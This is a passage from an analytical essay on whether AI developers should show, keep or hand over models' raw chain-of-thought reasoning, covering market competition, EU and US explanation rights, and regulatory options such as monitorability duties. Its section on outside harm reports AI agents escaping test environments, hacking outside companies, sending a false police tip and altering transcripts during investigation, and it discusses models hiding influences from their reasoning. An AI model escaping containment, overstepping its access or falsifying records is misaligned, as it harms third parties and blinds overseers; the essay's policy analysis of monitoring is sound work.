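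Maricopa County in Arizona had no such rule pending when it introduced voluntary restaurant grades in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58 percent of later inspections led to a grade being posted online. Restaurants with worse results generally posted less often, as the theory predicts, but the best A restaurants also posted less often than weaker A restaurants. They favor the explanation that a restaurant with a strong reputation can show confidence by not posting its grade.

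More competition does not reliably produce more disclosure either. Dranove and Jin describe Jin's study of American health maintenance organisations, a kind of health insurance plan, only half of which voluntarily disclosed their quality. Some were assessed and then told the assessors not to publish the result, so expense was not what stopped them. The plans that disclosed early tended to be in highly competitive markets, yet the overall disclosure rate was lower in those markets. Jin's explanation was that plans disclose to stand out from rivals, so they have less reason to disclose once several rivals have done so.

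### What competition did to visible reasoning

DeepSeek's R1 is the best example of the market influencing what users see of a model's reasoning. When the company released R1 in January 2025, it showed the raw reasoning to every user. According to Asimov Addendum, the feature became hugely popular and put pressure on Western developers to be more open.

OpenAI responded within weeks, changing o3-mini by 7 February to show more of its reasoning, according to Jackson's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (2025). The brief overviews OpenAI had previously offered made it hard for programmers to follow a model's logic and adjust their prompts, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, a reviewer who had criticised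 o3-mini for showing so little next to DeepSeek called the new version "a big step forward".

OpenAI conceded less than this suggests. Chen, Deng and colleagues gave both companies' apps the same mathematics puzzle in March 2025. DeepSeek's app tended to show thorough working, including the points where the model wrote "Wait" and changed course. OpenAI's app hid the reasoning until they clicked on it, then showed a short version that sometimes looked like a summary. Customers who used o1 and o3-mini through the API still got no reasoning, although they paid for every token of it.

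Access to raw reasoning peaked in early 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed its raw reasoning, which VentureBeat counted among the model's key advantages over OpenAI's o1 and o3. In May 2025 Google replaced the raw text with summaries, and programmers protested on its forum. One called the change a "massive regression". Some said they now had to guess why the model had failed, and others said the raw text had helped them enormously in tuning agents.

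Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and did not affect the model's performance. He said that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, and that the summaries were a first step towards making reasoning available through the API, which had not offered it before. He accepted that some programmers needed the raw text and said that restoring it in AI Studio, Google's workbench for programmers, was "something we can explore". In October 2026 Google's documentation for programmers still listed only summaries.

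Anthropic moved in the same direction in smaller steps. In 2025 Asimov Addendum called Anthropic's policy the most transparent of those it compared, because Anthropic showed the full reasoning. Later Claude models returned summaries. Up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic made the first few lines of a summary more detailed than the rest, which it said was particularly helpful for people refining their prompts. Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning is summarized from the first token. Opus 4.7, released by 16 April 2026, returns no readable reasoning unless the customer asks for it. On that date Willison (2026), in *llm-anthropic 0.25*, announced a version of his Claude software with a new option for displaying the reasoning.

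xAI followed a similar path. Grok 3 showed its reasoning even to free users in March 2025, while customers who use Grok 4.7 through the API get only an encrypted copy. DeepSeek's raw text was available throughout, so competition from it was enough to win a fuller summary from OpenAI but did not stop three other companies from showing less.

### Why the large developers converged on hiding

The main reason is probably that disclosure hurts some developers more than others. In the example with ten sellers, disclosure costs every seller the same amount, but the developer of the best AI model has the most to lose from showing its model's reasoning, because that text is the most useful to a rival that wants to copy the model. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral lose very little by showing theirs, since anyone can download the models and generate the reasoning. The leading developers therefore hide their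 models' reasoning and the open ones show it, which is the reverse of what unravelling predicts, and customers have learned that a silent developer may well have the better model.

Google's case supports this explanation. Google removed the raw reasoning text from AI Studio, which programmers use to see what a model is doing, when it could have kept the text there behind a switch. A wish for a cleaner display would explain the change in the Gemini app, where most people don't read the reasoning, but not the change in AI Studio. VentureBeat pointed out that hiding the text also made Gemini harder to distil.

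A second reason is that unravelling needs buyers who notice when a developer withholds something and punish it, and most buyers aren't looking. Kilpatrick's remark about the Gemini app fits what economists have found in other markets. When the US government published quality ratings of health plans for its retired employees, the ratings led only 0.7 percent of them to switch plans, according to research that Dranove and Jin describe. Those who switched gained about $160 a year each, but the average gain across all the retirees was $1.11. A developer that looks at its average user could similarly conclude that showing reasoning is worth little, even if the text is worth a great deal to the few who use it to find faults.

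Raw reasoning may also make a model look bad. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. He suggested, in what he called a cynical explanation, that OpenAI originally decided to hide raw reasoning because it realised people would notice how incoherent the text was. If he is right, developers share an interest in keeping such text hidden. Dranove and Jin describe a similar shared interest among cigarette makers. No manufacturer wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others, because the information would have put people off cigarettes altogether.

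If developers hide the reasoning text to prevent distillation, the market outcome may reflect a real risk, and a law requiring disclosure could do more harm than good. But customers have no reason to accept secrecy that protects developers from embarrassment.

### Open-weight models as the alternative

VentureBeat saw Google's change as an opportunity for open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but it quoted nobody who had switched to one. Switching is a realistic option for only some customers.

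Few businesses own machines that can run R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time. The others can rent it from a hosting company, which will usually return the reasoning. They have to trust the host to pass on what the model actually wrote, but they can check by running the same prompts through another host. Smaller models can run on a single machine. Chen, Deng and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on R1's reasoning, rivalled o1-mini.

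The harder problem is that buyers may have to give up quality to get transparency. VentureBeat described a company's head of technology as choosing between a top-performing but opaque model and a more transparent one that the company can integrate with greater confidence. An open model may be good enough for sorting invoices, and in that case the market works as its supporters say it should. But a hospital that wants the strongest available model for a difficult diagnosis, with its reasoning open to inspection, cannot buy that from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google on standard terms at any price.

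The supply of open models also depends on a few companies continuing to publish them. A company that publishes to catch up with the leaders may have less reason to publish once it has caught up.

### Paying for text that nobody outside can read

A market works better when buyers can check what they are paying for. The customer in OpenAI's sample bill pays for at least six reasoning tokens for each token in the answer, but can read only the answer and has to take the rest on trust. Anthropic tells customers that the number of tokens it bills will not match the number they see.

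Customers can partly control how much reasoning they pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic let them set a model's effort level and cap its total output, though Anthropic describes the effort setting as soft guidance and the cap as the only strict limit. Customers cannot turn reasoning off on several recent Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so anyone who objects to paying for hidden reasoning has to do without those models.

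None of this means that the counts are wrong. A large developer caught overcharging would face serious consequences, but customers would have difficulty catching it. DeepSeek charged for reasoning in the same way in 2025 but returned the text, so its customers could count the tokens. Chen, Deng and colleagues noted that customers could even buy the reasoning alone, by limiting the answer to one token, and have a cheaper model use it to write the answer.

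Defenders of the market can reply that customers don't need to check the token count. A business can send the same hundred tasks to two developers and compare the quality of the answers and the total cost. This is a sensible way to choose a supplier, but it is less useful for finding out whether a bill doubled since last month because the tasks became harder, the model's reasoning became needlessly long or the developer miscounted.

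Auditors could check the number of reasoning tokens billed without publishing the reasoning. Chen, Deng and colleagues propose regular audits of whether the reasoning that developers show to the public is clear and safe. An auditor with access to the raw reasoning for a random sample of requests could also count the tokens and compare them with the bills. Asimov Addendum would give full reasoning to businesses that use AI in critical applications, and those businesses could count the tokens themselves. Customers of some developers can already make a rough check, because they receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which should be longer when the reasoning is longer. A short copy with a large bill for reasoning may indicate a problem, though a developer could defeat the check by padding the copy.

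Even with an accurate count, customers could not tell whether the reasoning was worth buying. A developer earns more when its model writes 30 pages on a simple problem than when it writes two, at least until customers notice the cost and leave.

### Who does the choosing

The customer in this market is often a deployer, whose interests can differ from those of the people it serves. A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications will choose one that is accurate and cheap. It may also prefer one that leaves no readable reasoning, since a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the text against the bank. Developers and banks could both be content with this, and competition between developers would not change it.

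Kilpatrick thought that raw reasoning might become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as they grow more complex and the people running them need to trace what went wrong. If so, deployers may eventually get more of it than they do now. The applicant, by contrast, can go to another bank but can't easily choose one for its openness, because she is unlikely to learn before she applies which model each bank uses or how much of the reasoning it keeps.

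## The case for a right of users and affected people to an explanation

Supporters of a legal right to an explanation think that anyone who has to live with an AI model's answer or decision should be able to find out how the system reached it, whether or not they are a customer. They think a loan applicant, for example, shouldn't have to choose her bank by how open its AI model is. She could use the right however little business she brings, and without first persuading an official that her case matters, which helps when the case is small.

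### Customers, users and affected people

Three different people could hold this right, and they want different things from it.

Customers have paid for the model's reasoning, which is one argument for letting them see it. A software company whose AI agent deletes the wrong files wants to read what the agent wrote beforehand, and the raw text would be more useful than a summary that may omit the mistake. But payment alone is a fairly weak ground for a legal right. Someone who pays an accountant by the hour can expect correct accounts and an itemised bill, but not necessarily the accountant's scratch paper. Large customers can also bargain for access to the reasoning.

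Users have to decide whether to rely on an answer. Someone who asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets needs to know what the advice is based on, such as an assumption that her kidneys are healthy. The raw reasoning might show that the model considered kidney disease and then stopped discussing it. An honest answer that stated the assumption and pointed to a source she could check would usually be more useful to her than the raw reasoning.

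People have to be able to contest decisions that affect them. An applicant turned down by a bank wants to know whether it used wrong information about her, whether its reason was lawful and what she could change. "Your card debts are too high for your income" gives her much more to dispute than forty pages in which a model considers, dismisses and reconsiders her debts. The raw reasoning is useful to her mainly as evidence, if she suspects that the bank's stated reason isn't the real one.

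Raw reasoning is most useful to paying customers, who have the weakest moral claim to it. Giving customers a right to it is also the riskiest option, since any company can become a customer, including one that wants to copy the model. People affected by the system's decisions have the strongest claim, because they didn't choose the system and may lose a loan or a job over it. But they mostly need an account of the reasons for a decision, which would be of little use to a rival developer.

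Existing law mainly protects affected people. The rights described below do little for users who rely on a chatbot's bad answer, because that answer is not usually a decision about them.

### What European data protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the GDPR's examples. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest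 the decision.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them and get a copy. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and an account of the likely consequences. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if a bank clerk weighs a model's recommendation against other evidence and decides for herself. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exception in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on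 it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A clerk who receives a score without reasons may have little else to base the decision on.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what counts as meaningful information. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not afford it.

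CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. The firm had said it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not explain how the firm had arrived at her score.

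The ruling was final, but CK still got nothing. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused on the ground that the firm had met its obligation, although the firm had supplied nothing new since the ruling. She challenged the refusal in court. The Vienna court that heard the case appointed an expert, who listed the least that CK would need:

- the personal data the firm had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
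- the formula that produced the score
- the value the firm had given her on each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert thought the firm should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account.

The Vienna court had reason to want a check. The information the firm had sent CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing, but the assessment that led to the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

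### What counts as meaningful information

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much information CK could demand. In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court reasoned partly that people have a right to contest an automated decision and can't do so effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives them a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and it must make clear which of their data the system used. A controller must provide it even if its system is complicated.

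The Court held that a firm could not meet this standard by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Vienna court could instead accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for three years instead of one. The Court added that the firm had to explain any difference between its real assessment and the one it had reported to CK.

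A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow a general exclusion like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

### What the judgment means for a chain of thought

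The case concerned a scoring system, and the Court did not discuss language models. If a bank used a language model to assess applicants, the judgment would probably not entitle them to its raw reasoning as their explanation. The bank also could not meet its duty by sending them that reasoning, because a chain of thought resembles the step-by-step description that the Court found inadequate. But the explanation has to describe the procedure that the bank actually applied, so a court might well want to see the raw text if an applicant accused the bank of inventing a reason.

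She may also be able to get some of it under Article 15, which entitles her to her personal data. The Court treated the credit profile that a company generates about a person as information that person can obtain. If a model wrote "gap in employment suggests unreliable income" while assessing her, that sentence is arguably her personal data too. The Court did not test this argument, and it helps her only if somebody kept the text in readable form. A bank that uses one of the large American commercial models normally has at most a summary or an encrypted copy.

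The bank still owes her an explanation. If it can't say why its model turned her down, it has to find out by testing the model, get more information from the developer or use a different model. An applicant's right can therefore give deployers a reason to demand openness from developers that cost and accuracy alone may not.

### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws also cover decisions in which a human takes part. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. According to the blog post *The Hollow Explanation* by SmarterArticles (2026), a borrower will be able to ask for human intervention, a review of the decision, and a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks.

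Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of AI systems used for the high-risk purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, the deployer owes the explanation, not the company that built the model.

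*Bank oceni klienta dzięki AI. Algorytm sprawdzi Twoje dochody i historię płatności*, in the Polish newspaper Dziennik.pl, considers how a right to an explanation would apply to a refused loan. The bank would not have to disclose the model's code, but telling the customer that she failed to meet "internal criteria" might not be enough if she could not learn which facts counted against her and how to correct a mistake.

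It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and the amendments did not change it, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

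However, Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* notes that the amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk as well as the duties for those systems. A bank could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that Article 86 applies to nothing before then. That argument seems at least as strong as the literal reading.

If a high-risk system is already in service when the postponed rules begin to apply, the Act will in most cases bind the company running it only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installed a scoring system in 2026 could keep it for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply. Banks that use language models might lose this exemption sooner because developers replace the models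 so often, but only if authorities treat a new model as a significant design change.

The postponed sections also require deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Until that requirement applies, an applicant may not know that such a system was used, and so may not know to ask for an explanation.

### Reasons for refusal in American lending

American lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, a lender must either tell a rejected applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a passing score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be the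 ones the lender actually relied on, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

Unlike the GDPR, the Act covers refusals by people as well as machines. The explanations it requires can be less detailed, because the lender does not have to say how a factor counted against the applicant or what would have changed the result.

A traditional scorecard adds up points for each fact about an applicant, so the reasons for a decision are easy to find. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. In this invented example, she scores 112 and they average 160.

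| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with credit limits | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Payment history | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| Recent applications for credit | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 33 | 3 |

The lender would tell the applicant that her debts were too high relative to her credit limits and that she had missed payments. Both reasons come from the calculation that led to the refusal.

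Decisions made by complex models are harder to explain. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator responsible for Regulation B, took the position in Circular 2022-03 that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, the Bureau warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason on its sample form if the real reason was different.

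The Bureau has since withdrawn both circulars. On 12 May 2025 it announced the withdrawal of 67 guidance documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists Circular 2022-03 among them, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists Circular 2023-03. The Bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but its notice stated that it should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review, according to RegReport's *Acting CFPB Head Vought Rescinds 67 Guidance Documents Issued Since 2011* (2025).

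The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. A lender that gives vague or false reasons still breaks the law, and the applicant can sue. But the regulator has withdrawn its statement that a complicated algorithm is no defence, so lenders that use one may feel less pressure to comply.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get | Who owes it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
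| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | An explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data | The controller, such as a credit-scoring firm | Applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation, human intervention and a review | The lender | Applies from 20 November 2026 |
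| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of an Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The deployer | Disputable until 2 December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, by people or machines | The specific principal reasons | The lender | Applies, without the withdrawn guidance on algorithms |

### How credit scores stopped being secret

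American borrowers once had as little access to their credit scores as most users now have to a model's raw reasoning. Fair Isaac designed the FICO score for lenders. By the late 1990s the score helped determine who got a mortgage and at what price, but lenders' contracts generally stopped them from showing it to the borrower. Fair Isaac argued that people would misunderstand a bare number, and that some would manipulate their scores if they knew how the system worked. AI developers similarly argue that raw reasoning could mislead readers and be misused.

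In early 2000 an online lender, E-Loan, began showing people their credit scores for free. Its data supplier soon cut it off, and the service ended. Competition had produced a more open seller, as it later did with DeepSeek, but the companies that controlled the scores could stop E-Loan from sharing them.

Public pressure and legislation then gave people the access to their credit scores that E-Loan could not. Fair Isaac published a list of the factors behind its scores later in 2000, and California passed a law that required lenders to show scores to people applying for home loans. In 2001 Fair Isaac and Equifax, one of the three large credit bureaus, began selling people their own scores online. In November 2003 Congress passed the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, which gave people nationwide the right to obtain a score from a credit bureau for a reasonable fee. The bureau must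 also give the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered the person's score.

Congress required disclosure of the score and the reasons for it but left the formula secret. Fair Isaac kept its business and gained a new one selling scores to consumers. Its worry about manipulation had some basis, but the problem proved manageable. Companies later sold people places as authorised users on strangers' well-managed credit cards, and Fair Isaac revised its formula in response.

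Disclosing raw reasoning would carry a risk that disclosing credit scores did not. A rival can learn almost nothing about the formula from a score and four reasons, but it can train a model directly on a chain of thought. The history of credit scoring is therefore encouraging for a right to reasons but offers little support for a right to the raw text.

### When the stated reason is not the cause

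A credit scorecard's reasons come from the calculation that produced the decision, but a language model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, so it can give a plausible reason that had little to do with the result. A bank's model might recommend refusing an applicant because she has changed jobs too often, when the deciding factor was her postcode. The raw reasoning might not mention the postcode either, since experiments have found that models sometimes leave out influences on their answers.

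The bank can test the model instead of asking it. Suppose the model approves her application in 8 of 100 runs. With a steadier job history, it approves 11 of 100, and with a different postcode, 70. The postcode mattered far more than the job history, whatever the model wrote. This gives the bank the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case, without anyone having to read the raw reasoning.

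Tests also have limits. The tester has to think of the right fact to change, and two facts may matter only in combination. If the developer has replaced the model since the decision, the bank would be testing the wrong one.

An accurate explanation of why a model made a decision does not show that the decision was right. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 paper in which three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular methods of explaining models cannot, for mathematical reasons, tell a person whether the decision about her was wrong. Similarly, the postcode test can't show whether people in that area really repay less often, or whether the bank may lawfully count their postcode against them. An applicant also can't tell from her own explanation whether the model turns down women more often than men, because that takes records of many decisions.

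### What a refused applicant can do with a reason

The right also faces the practical objection that most people would gain little from it. An applicant who is told that her debts are too high probably knew that already. The raw reasoning might give her thousands of words of second-guessing, with no indication of which passages affected the decision. CK had a better case than most, yet she was still in court more than five years after winning. SmarterArticles calls the likely result a "hollow explanation", legally defensible but almost useless to the recipient.

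Defenders can reply that, in the same case, the Vienna court could see that the firm's account contradicted the refusal only because the law had made the firm tell CK something. An applicant may also find that a bank has confused her with someone of the same name, or counted a loan she has repaid. She can spot such mistakes without technical knowledge, but only if she knows what the bank relied on.

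The right can also protect people who never use it. A bank that must be able to give true reasons for every refusal has to choose a system whose refusals it can explain. If neither tests nor records can establish why a model turns people down, defenders would say the bank shouldn't use it for lending, which was the regulator's position in 2022. But this could rule out a more complex model that might predict repayment better and approve some people whom a scorecard would refuse.

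The objection is much stronger against a right to see the model's raw reasoning than against a right to be given reasons, and defenders can concede this and keep most of their case. The applicant would get a short explanation in plain language. If she disputed it, her lawyer or a court could compare it with the raw text and with test results. A mismatch would justify harder questions, though it wouldn't prove that the bank had lied, since the model's text may itself be wrong. Somebody would have to keep the raw text in a form that a court can read, and neither Article 15 of the GDPR nor Article 86 of the AI Act requires a bank or a developer to do so.

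## The case for letting regulators decide

A right to reasons works better if somebody has kept the model's raw reasoning in a form that a court can read. A refused loan applicant can't arrange that herself, because she only learns she needs it after the bank has decided. A regulator can require these records in advance and inspect them without waiting for a complaint.

Supporters of regulation want a public body to set the minimum that developers must show, keep and hand over, because people outside the company bear much of the risk.

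### Harm to people outside the bargain

The market argument leaves out everyone except developers and their customers. It holds that a developer may as well hide its model's reasoning if secrecy is worth more to it than the text is to its customers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists similar incidents. OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of another company's test environment and hacked several businesses.

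The victims had no contract with the developer that could have given them a say in how it monitored its agents. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI that cannot be monitored undermines accountability, and that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability".

The investigation at OpenAI depended heavily on readable reasoning. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days there. Their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' writing and the message board the agents used to communicate. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

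METR found that agents had altered about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, and it could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. But without the transcripts, the investigators would have had little evidence except the damage and the message board.

OpenAI concluded in its own report on the breach that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but it was not running that system at the time. Developers justify hiding raw reasoning partly by saying they need to monitor it, so a regulator could reasonably ask them to prove that they monitor it.

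### Reasons that outsiders cannot check

Developers have both safety and commercial reasons to hide a model's reasoning, and outsiders usually can't tell which motive was decisive in a given case. A regulator could find out by asking a developer for its internal estimate of how much copying the secrecy prevents, and by comparing a sample of raw reasoning with the summaries that customers received. It could do both in confidence, so the developer would not have to show rivals the text to justify withholding it.

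A regulator could also set different rules for different cases. For instance, it could let a developer withhold raw reasoning text from the public but require the developer to release it to a hospital that has agreed not to train on it. Developers can already make such exceptions, but they have no duty to, and every refusal protects them from some risk.

### The monitorability tax

Competition might also lead developers to abandon readable reasoning. Today's reasoning models have to put their intermediate results into words, one token at a time. Developers could instead build models that pass themselves long lists of numbers, which researchers call "neuralese". Such models might reach the same answers and cost less to run, but nobody could read their reasoning without tools that barely exist yet.

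*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think-tank, describes this as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept their models monitorable, but each developer might stop doing so for fear of losing to the others. The report calls what a developer gives up by staying monitorable the "monitorability tax", and weighs it against the benefit to society.

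An invented example shows why the size of the tax matters. Suppose there are five developers, and each can keep its model readable or switch to a cheaper, unreadable design. Each switch does 4 units of damage to every developer, including the one that switches, because accidents drive away customers and bring lawsuits. It also does 30 units of damage to the public, for a total of 50.

| Tax | One developer deciding alone | All five deciding together | Best for everyone, including the public |
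|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stays readable: switching saves 2 and costs it 4 | Stay readable | Stay readable |
| 10 | Switches: it saves 10 and loses 4 | Stay readable: if all switched, each would save 10 and lose 20 | Stay readable |
| 30 | Switches | Switch: each would save 30 and lose 20 | Stay readable: each switch saves 30 and does 50 of damage |
| 60 | Switches | Switch | Switch: each switch saves 60 and does 50 of damage |

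With a tax of 2, nobody needs a rule. At 10, the developers would all gain from an agreement to stay readable, but each would also gain by secretly breaking it, so they would need a way to check on one another. At 30, the public would need the developers to stay readable, but they would not agree to it and only a law would make them do it. At 60, the law would do more harm than good.

Nobody knows which row describes the real industry. In a blog post, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of the report's co-authors described an informal survey that he and his colleagues had made of technical AI safety researchers. The median guess was that neuralese would be ten times as efficient by the time AI matches general human abilities, though answers varied hugely. He thought that coordination might fail if the gain was more than about threefold. A tenfold gain would therefore make the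 prospects for coordination poor, but the guesses concern a technology that has yet to outperform ordinary reasoning models.

OpenAI has measured a different, smaller cost of making models easier to monitor. According to its paper *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. A developer can make this trade today by choosing a different model size, with no new design. But it has a reason not to, since the extra computing costs money and its customers would see little benefit.

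People inside the companies share the worry. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the chance to monitor models this way "fragile" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Their co-author Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned against a race into unmonitorability in September 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. At the same time, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's newest model appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. One model doesn't establish a trend, but the coordination argument predicts that a company would warn of a race while moving in that direction itself.

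Developers have agreed on some voluntary norms. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) encourages them to publish evaluations of monitorability and, "all else equal", to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". The qualification weakens the norm, because competition usually gives developers other considerations to weigh.

A national law also has a weakness, because it binds only developers within its reach. If two of the five developers in the example are abroad and switch to unreadable models, customers may move to those developers. If they do, the law will have changed who sells such models without reducing how many people use them. Delaney and colleagues therefore include international agreements among their options and sketch ways to verify compliance with each option.

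### Display, retention, access and readability

A regulator would have to choose among several duties to impose, and the case for regulation is much stronger for some than for others.

A display duty would require developers to show users the raw reasoning, or a summary that meets some standard. Most people who call for transparency have this in mind, and developers' objections about copying and harmful content are strongest against this kind of duty. A regulator could still require something narrower, such as a notice that the text on the screen is a summary by another model.

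A retention duty would require someone to keep the raw reasoning for a set period. A chain of thought of 25,000 tokens takes up roughly 100 kilobytes, so a billion of them would need about 100 terabytes, which is cheap to store for a company that runs data centres. The larger problem is privacy, because a model's reasoning often repeats what the user typed, and some deployers choose a service under which the developer keeps nothing. A regulator could meet that objection by using the encrypted copies that deployers already receive. The deployer would store the copy, and the developer would hold the key and have to decrypt the text if a court ordered it.

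Under an access duty, developers would have to let authorities or outside evaluators read raw reasoning, usually in confidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that developers should provide such access. It also asks them to publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects by reading it, and how much the reading adds. The paper's audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four.

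Finally, a regulator could require that models keep producing reasoning that people can read. This requirement would most directly address the coordination problem, but it would be the hardest to write. An order to "reason in English" would achieve little if the model did its important reasoning in its activations and wrote down something else.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies report something more measurable, each important model's "opaque serial depth", which is roughly the longest run of computation the model can do without writing anything readable. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as products. Outsiders would verify the reports, not necessarily by seeing the designs, since they could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. Companies would also publish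 a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. Redwood addresses the proposal to companies, but a legislature could turn most of it into law. Redwood accepts that the reports would reveal some intellectual property.

### What European law requires

None of the provisions described here or in the next part entitles a user to see a model's raw reasoning, though some could allow an official to see it.

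The EU's AI Act places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applications. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces.

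The Act does not specify whether an "event" includes a model's reasoning. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. According to RGPD's *Article 12 Record keeping*, logs for those systems must cover the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A bank could probably comply by logging which version of its model it was running and that the model recommended refusal at 14:02. A regulator could argue that nobody can trace such a system without its reasoning, but the text does not clearly require logging it.

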